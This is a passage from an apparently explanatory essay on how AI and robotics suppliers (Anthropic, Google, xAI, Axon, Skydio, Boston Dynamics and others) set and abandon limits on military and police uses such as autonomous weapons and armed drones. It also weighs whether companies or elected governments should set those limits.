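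Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. According to press reports in April, a Google agreement said the company's AI "should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google had been stricter in 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

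One company's refusal therefore does little to keep a human in control if others can supply something similar. Suppose four companies could each provide a suitable model, and each had an even chance of refusing. If they decided independently, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen. The threat of being labeled a supply chain risk and the prospect of winning a rival's contract both make each refusal less likely.

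### Police suppliers change their minds

Companies that sell to the police have made similar promises, though usually about arming a machine that an officer controls, not about autonomy.

In June 2022, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones to stop such attacks. Weeks earlier, its AI ethics board, a panel of outside experts, had voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of the drones. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of the announcement. The board could advise Axon but had no power to block its projects. The public resignations had more effect than the vote, but members could resign only once.

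Axon does not appear to have sold a Taser-armed drone since. It set up a new advisory council. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for police operations inside buildings, so Axon now owns more of the technology it would need to build an armed drone.

Another of Axon's limits has weakened. In 2019 the company followed its ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on police body cameras. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. Axon called this early research, but it ended a refusal that had lasted about six years, and no legislature had to vote for the change.

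Skydio, one of the largest suppliers of drones to American police, changed its public position on arming drones in 2026. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had wrongly led people to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF quotes him as calling it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seemed bad to them. EFF concluded that Skydio would not restrict how customers use its drones. That may be right, but Bry was answering a question about the military, and Skydio could still treat police departments differently.

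Robot makers tried a joint pledge, which might have stopped customers from going to a rival. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. The companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, and the pledge set no penalty for breaking it.

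Ghost Robotics, which had already displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog at an Army trade show in 2021, did not sign. Signing also doesn't let a company control what buyers do with its robots. In 2024, Chinese soldiers trained in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that resembled Unitree's. It is unclear how they got it, but a robot that anyone can buy can easily reach an army through a reseller.

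### Should companies set these limits at all?

The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A company that can veto a military operation for a good reason could also veto one for a bad reason, such as a commercial interest in another country. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a crucial supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

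This is a strong argument against giving a company a say in individual operations. It is weaker against a limit both sides can read before signing, because a government that dislikes the limit can buy elsewhere. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin noted in March that everyone in the case agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude, and she treated the choice of limits as a policy question her court could not answer (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*).

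The argument for elected government also assumes that elected officials have set a limit, but Congress has not required a person to approve each attack. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore leaves the matter mostly to the Pentagon's own directive. EFF describes a similar gap in policing, arguing that whether police arm drones depends more on companies' ethics than on laws.

Until there is such a law, a supplier's refusal is better than nothing, but few other limits can be removed by so few people. A chief executive can abandon it in an interview, or a customer can change suppliers. It lasts longest when the product is hard to replace, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude.

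A supplier's refusal does more to alert the public and legislators. The details of military AI contracts are often secret, so without Anthropic's refusal the public might not have learned that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limit on autonomous weapons beyond the law. The Congressional Research Service wrote a briefing on the dispute for legislators, who can set limits that bind every supplier. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's requirements for supervising autonomous weapons, a weapon that no operator could supervise would fall outside "all lawful uses". A company could then refuse to help build one without losing the contract to a rival.
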